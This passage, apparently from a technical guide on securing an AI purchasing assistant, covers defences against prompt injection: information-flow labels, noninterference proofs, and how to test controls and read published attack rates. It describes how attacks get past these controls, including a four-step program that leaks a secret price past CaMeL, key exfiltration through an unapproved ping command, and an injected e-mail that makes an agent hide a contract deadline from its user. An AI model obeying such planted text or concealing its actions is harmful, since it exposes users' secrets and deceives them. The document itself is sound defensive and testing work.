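Noninterference is the strongest property that designers of these systems try to prove. For secrets, it means that changing only the secret parts of an input can't change the result seen by a reader without access to them. For integrity, it means that changing the untrusted parts can't change a result labelled as trusted.

Information can leak through the choice of steps even if no step copies a secret. CaMeL blocks a program that directly sends an e-mail if the price in a restricted contract is above $100. Garby and colleagues show how a less direct program gets past it. Adapted to the purchasing example, it has four steps:

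1. Set two variables, "high" and "low", to true. Neither is secret.
2. If the restricted price is above $100, set "low" to false.
3. If "low" is true, set "high" to false.
4. If "high" is true, e-mail B the word "yes".

If the price is above $100, "low" becomes false and gets a secret label. The program skips the change in step 3, so "high" stays true without a secret label, and B gets the e-mail. If the price is lower, "high" becomes false and B gets nothing. CaMeL raises a variable's label only if the program changes the variable, so it misses the information revealed by a skipped change. Researchers have known of this kind of leak since the 1970s.

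In CaMeL, B's note can't cause such a program to be written, because the planning model doesn't read the bid. A misleading tool description or a mistake by the planning model could still produce one. SPA excludes this example because it checks both branches in advance and doesn't let a branch change an existing variable.

CaMeL can also leak information in a way its label checks don't cover. After the checks block a program, an ordinary loop runs it again. Each block can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question about a secret, so repeated runs can reveal many answers. Ten are enough to find a whole-dollar price below $1,024.

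Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, to close these gaps. It labels every value, as well as the conversation with the model. If a program tries to add a message to a public conversation because of a secret condition, the language stops it, since the message's presence alone would reveal the condition.

They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including code that the model writes while the agent is running. A computer checked the proof. FIDES has a comparable theorem for one fixed agent loop, while CaMeL has none. Because a model's answers are partly random, the theorem compares the probabilities of results. These must be equal if both runs always finish. If they sometimes don't, then

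Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂)/2

where Δ is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of the visible results, and d₁ and d₂ are the chances that each run doesn't finish. If one run always finishes and the other fails 10 per cent of the time, Δ is at most 5 per cent. A secret can therefore still affect whether a program finishes.

The theorem holds however the model behaves, even if the model obeys B's note, as long as the labels are correct. A program may raise a value's trust level with an explicit command, which a reviewer can find in the code. Raising the level weakens the integrity guarantee but not the secrecy guarantee.

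Kravchenko and colleagues prove only that, if APPA's software works and the company has described the tools correctly, no tool call that fails the label requirements goes ahead without an approval within the set limits. They don't claim noninterference, and they leave out leaks through the timing of actions.

### Writing the policies and approving exceptions

Someone has to give every tool a label and a rule, and one omission can be enough for an attack to succeed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Many commands that could send data out required human approval, but "ping", which tests a network connection, did not. An instruction hidden in a file could make the assistant read a secret key and ping an address containing it, which would send the key to the attacker's server.

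APPA reduces the initial work by letting a company start with unlabelled tools. Results from these tools have an unknown label, which doesn't block anything until an action depends on it. The system then tries to determine the label by an approved method and blocks the action if it can't. The company can start by describing the tools that send e-mails or make payments. It still has to describe them correctly, because neither APPA nor SPA can detect a wrong policy.

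Human approval can also fail, because people who see many requests stop reading them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error as a cause of two of the eleven real attacks it analyses. APPA can use fixed rules for routine cases, such as sending an unchanged confirmation to a bidder's registered address. But each approval covers only one call, so cases that need a person may produce more requests than they would under a general permission. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to future work.

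### When the plan depends on the bid

An assistant can't plan everything in advance if the employee asks it to follow section 4 of B's bid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this is common, since users often leave out details that the agent must find as it works. It compares the agent to a web browser, which runs code from other sites but limits what that code can do. A browser can usually identify which site the code came from, but an agent often can't identify the source of an instruction.

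SPA allows conditional plans, but any step that depends on an untrusted condition is also untrusted. When the employee asks the assistant to order from B if B can deliver within 30 days, the order depends on B's answer and gets trust level 1. A purchasing system that requires level 2 would reject the order even though the employee asked for it. The company could accept level 1 for small orders or have the employee confirm each order. For section 4, the software could raise the trust level of only the steps that the employee has approved.

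### False figures that trigger no action

B's false claim that A's price cap is 12 per cent does harm even though the assistant does nothing unusual. The planning model arranges a comparison, the reading model reports what B wrote, and the assistant shows the result to the employee. If SPA could display only text with trust level 2, it would hide the false cap, but it would also hide B's real price and delivery time. If the minimum were level 1, it would show all three.

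A branch with fixed fields doesn't help either, because 12 per cent is a valid value for a price cap. The rule that accepts A's cap only from a signed contract would reject this figure, but the company can't write such a rule for every claim in a bid. If the employee believes the comparison and enters the order personally, a program that checks only the assistant's actions can't stop it.

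## Testing whether the controls hold

The purchasing assistant now has permission checks, trust labels, filters and a program that blocks forbidden e-mails. Researchers have published success rates for such controls, but they tested them on other documents and often against attackers who didn't know about the defence. The company therefore has to test its own system. It can run the tests on a copy of the system, with invented secrets in the contracts and a mail server that records messages without sending them.

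### Three measurements

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use three measures for agents that read outside text:

- Benign utility is the share of runs without an attack in which the agent completes the user's task.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which it still completes that task.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which it carries out the attacker's task.

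Suppose the company runs 100 comparisons with supplier B's note in the bid. In 60 of them, the assistant completes the comparison and ignores the note. In 15, it completes the comparison but also sends the contracts. In five, it sends the contracts without finishing the comparison, and in 20 it stops without doing either. Utility under attack is 75 per cent and attack success is 20 per cent. Only 60 per cent of the runs were both useful and safe, and the company should record that share too because it can't be calculated from the other two figures.

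An assistant can have a low attack success rate because it does very little. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* compares two defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The detector PromptGuard, which withholds any document it flags, stopped slightly more attacks than PIPETTE's training method. But the agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16 per cent of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 58 per cent for the trained agent. Training can also make a model less useful on clean documents. After one kind of training against attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 15 per cent of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 40 per cent.

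The testers should check the recorded e-mails, because an assistant that has sent the contracts may not mention it in its reply. For B's false claim about the 12 per cent price cap, they have to check the comparison itself.

### Changing one thing at a time

To measure the effect of length, the testers keep the question, the bid and the note the same and add clean contracts until the input grows from 130,000 to 600,000 tokens. To measure the effect of position, they move the note within the bid, then move the bid within the context window. To measure the effect of source, they deliver the same note in a bid, an e-mail, a web page and the employee's own request.

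The last of these matters because employees do paste text from suppliers' documents. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training to recognise injected instructions in tool results made early versions of the model more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted.

Testing one factor at a time can miss failures that need a combination. For example, a note at the end of a bid may work only when the input is long. After testing each factor alone, the testers should therefore test the worst length, position and source together.

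Detecting a small difference takes many runs. Liu and colleagues report that with 100 cases, as in LongPIBench, the 95 per cent margin can be as wide as 9.6 percentage points either way. A rise from 20 to 28 per cent could therefore be chance. Using the same tasks in both conditions and comparing the results pair by pair usually gives a more precise answer. The expense is modest. At the Qwen3 price without a cache, 300 runs with a full window cost about $50, or $250 if the agent rereads everything five times per run.

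Tests should also compare full loading and retrieval on the same documents and record what entered the window. Suppose the attack succeeds in 15 of 100 runs with full loading and eight of 100 with retrieval, but the search returns the note in only 40 of the retrieval runs. The attack then succeeds in 20 per cent of the retrieval runs where the note entered the window. Retrieval looks safer here only because the search often misses the note, and B could reword the note to match likely questions.

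### What would count as failure

The company should set its limits before it sees any results.

| Control | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Permission filter | A buyer asks about restricted contracts, including one that the legal team has just restricted | One restricted passage enters the window |
| Guard against false facts | B's 12% cap is in the collection with the genuine 3% clause | The answer gives 12%, or the filter removes the genuine clause, more often than the limit allows |
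| Labels as advice to the model | The same questions with and without labels | The labels don't reduce errors |
| Labels checked by a program | The model cites B's bid for the current supplier's cap | The program accepts the figure once |
| Model training | Attackers rewrite the note while the other controls are off | Attacks succeed as often as before training, or benign utility falls below the limit |
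| Screening | Clean bids and bids with newly written notes | The software misses more notes or flags more clean bids than the limits allow |
| Check on actions | A script attempts every forbidden action | One forbidden message gets through, or the check blocks too many legitimate tasks |

The permission filter and the programs that check labels and actions fail the test if they make even one error, because it reveals a bug or a missing rule that an attacker could use again. The other controls will sometimes fail, so the company has to compare their error rates with the limits it has set.

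The script in the last row replaces the model. Damianakis and Psounis note that designs such as CaMeL resist injected text by construction, so rewording the text can't test them. A script can find a missing rule by trying every tool with every kind of label, without first needing injected text that changes a model's behavior.

The testers should test each control alone before testing them together. Otherwise, a working check on e-mails could hide a filter that never catches anything, and nobody would notice until B's text influenced an answer that involved no e-mail.

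### Why fixed attack lists mislead

Testing against a public list of known attacks is easy and repeatable, but it can make a defence look stronger than it is. The developer may have trained the defence on the same attacks, and real attackers change their text when an attack fails. Damianakis and Psounis quote Anthropic's warning that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security".

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting around a model's safety rules. The researchers used software that proposed an attack, scored the result and built on the best attempts, and they also held a competition with more than 500 people. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the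 defences failed against the adaptive attacks more than 90 per cent of the time.

Several of the methods that failed are ones the company might consider. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and against repeating the user's request after the document. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Attackers got past PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors, 71 per cent of the time. MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, failed in 76 per cent of cases when the attacker didn't know how it worked and in 95 per cent when the attacker did.

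Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power, and some received a detector's confidence score after each attempt. B would have less help. The study shows that a determined attacker can break these defences, but it doesn't estimate how often B would succeed.

Adaptive attacks also don't always do much better than fixed ones. In Google's tests of defences for Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks raised the success rate in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much newer model, AutoPI succeeded in six of 97 AgentDojo scenarios, while the fixed attack it started from succeeded in four. A stronger attacking model might have succeeded in more. The company should run both kinds of test and base its decision on the higher rate.

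Human testers are still useful. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' search software succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The company should tell its testers exactly how the controls work, since B may find out. After fixing a weakness, the company should test again with attacks that it didn't use to design the fix.

### The public competition

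*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan organised with AI developers and government institutes. The competition ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

In each scenario, the participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an e-mail or a web page. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. In one example, an e-mail made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

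The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at times, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on agents that used tools, like the purchasing assistant, succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for computer-use agents and 2.5 per cent for coding agents.

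The 0.5 per cent figure for Opus 4.5 is incomplete on its own, because participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results. Attacks that had worked on this model also worked on the others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. The company therefore shouldn't conclude that a strong model is safe because attacks developed on a weak, cheap one all fail against it. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models, so a successful attack may need only small changes to work elsewhere.

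The researchers also reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time. The company should therefore run each note several times. If a note works half the time, a single run has a 50 per cent chance of missing it, but four independent runs have only about a 6 per cent chance of all missing it.

Participants saw the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates include many failed attempts, and a skilled attacker would succeed more often than average. The published margin of error for tool use is only ±0.14 points and appears to be calculated as if every attempt were independent. A few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes, so the real uncertainty must be wider.

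The models are from 2025, and most ran without step-by-step reasoning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. A public contest against agents in commercial use is planned next.

### When more attacks produced a weaker defence

Developers also train models on successful attacks. He et al. tested whether training on a larger collection of attacks makes a model more resistant. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282.

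The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. Under the most successful kind, the copy trained on the larger collection carried out the attacker's task in 19 of 40 cases, and the other copy in 11.

This is a small sample. If the copies were equally vulnerable and their results independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons, but only by one or two tasks (11 against 10, and 8 against 6), and it produced the stronger defence by one task in the third. Help Net Security reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

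The likely explanation is that an automated attacker finds one approach that works and repeats it in different words. To test this, He and colleagues had a language model rate how well the approaches in each collection explained a separate set of attacks. For both attackers, the rating stopped improving early. When the researchers rewarded their own attacker for finding new approaches, its rating kept rising. They don't claim that repetition explains the whole gap, and nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement.

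AutoPI provides further evidence that an attack method can succeed more often while using fewer techniques. Against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, one version improved on a strong existing attack and succeeded in 67 per cent of AgentDojo's scenarios, using 20 of the 34 techniques in a published list. Another version, which tried every technique in turn, succeeded in only 43 per cent with the same number of attempts but found uses for 31 techniques. The second version would be more useful to a company looking for gaps in its defences. A supplier that advertises tests with "thousands of attacks" should also be able to say how many different techniques they included.

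### Injection rates in system cards

Developers now publish prompt injection results when they release a model, mostly in system cards. The table lists several from 2026. VentureBeat is the source for Claude Opus 4.8's browser test, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechFeed are the sources for the other Claude results, and Damianakis and Psounis are the source for the Gemini results.

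| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, per attempt, safeguards off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, per attempt, safeguards on | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt / 15 attempts | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt / 15 attempts | 0.2% / 2.0% |
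| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Adaptive attacker, 150 attempts | 40% of scenarios |

The two Claude models can be compared on the Gray Swan benchmark, where the newer one is clearly better. But Opus 5's 2 per cent can't be compared directly with Gemini's 40 per cent, because Gemini's attacker had ten times as many attempts and could adapt, whereas the Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,130 existing attacks. When Google restricted Gemini's attacker to one technique, the success rate was 64 per cent in the same scenarios, so the more general search had missed successful attacks.

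OpenAI reports its results in yet another way. The GPT-5.5 card gave a score for robustness to known attacks (higher is better) and covered only connections to outside services. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher rates for attacks arriving through tools and outside content. The higher rates are the relevant ones for the purchasing assistant.

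Attack success rates can depend more on the test than on the model. In the public competition, 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.7 per cent with one attempt and 63 per cent with 100. In Anthropic's browser extension, the rate was 8.0 per cent for the model alone and 1.4 per cent with improved safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a rate of 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

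Tests also change between releases. The current Gray Swan benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best score, and Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark. A buyer can use system cards to choose which models to test, but should compare those models using the same documents, tools, safeguards and number of attempts.

### What no successes in 300 trials can show

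Suppose the company tries 300 notes and none succeeds. If each trial is independent and has the same probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A rate of about 1 per cent is therefore still possible. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. If the company later received 10,000 hostile documents and the true rate was 1 per cent, it could expect

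10,000 × 0.01 = 100

successful attacks. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a success, and even that would allow about 10 successes in 10,000 documents. By the same calculation, no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios allows a rate of up to 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios.

The 300 trials may not all be independent. If the testers write 30 notes and run each one ten times, and the ten runs of each note always agree, they effectively have only 30 trials. The limit is then 9.5 per cent.

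An attacker who adapts causes a more serious problem, because the calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. Suppose B can choose from 1,000 wordings and five of them always work. A wording chosen at random succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time. A test of 300 random choices would find none of the five with a probability of

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

The company would then report, correctly, that random notes succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But if B tries the wordings one after another, it will need about 170 tries on average to find one that works. After that, B can reuse that wording and succeed every time.

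B can't try 170 bids on the real assistant without attracting attention, but it could practise on its own copy of the same model. It could also use another strong model, since attacks in the public competition often worked on several models. Keeping outsiders away from the assistant therefore slows the search for a successful bid but doesn't prevent it.

The company also cannot work out the danger from a single-attempt rate. If attempts against Opus 4.5 had been independent, a single-attempt success rate of 4.7 per cent would have meant success in 38 per cent of cases within ten attempts and 99 per cent within 100. The reported rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent, probably because attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, a difference that an average over all attempts conceals.

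A better adaptive test gives the attackers a fixed budget, such as 200 attempts in each of 30 purchasing scenarios, and counts the scenarios in which they succeed at least once. If they never succeed, the company bases its calculation on 30 trials, not 6,000, so the limit is again 9.5 per cent. That limit applies only to similar scenarios and to attackers with the same skill and budget.
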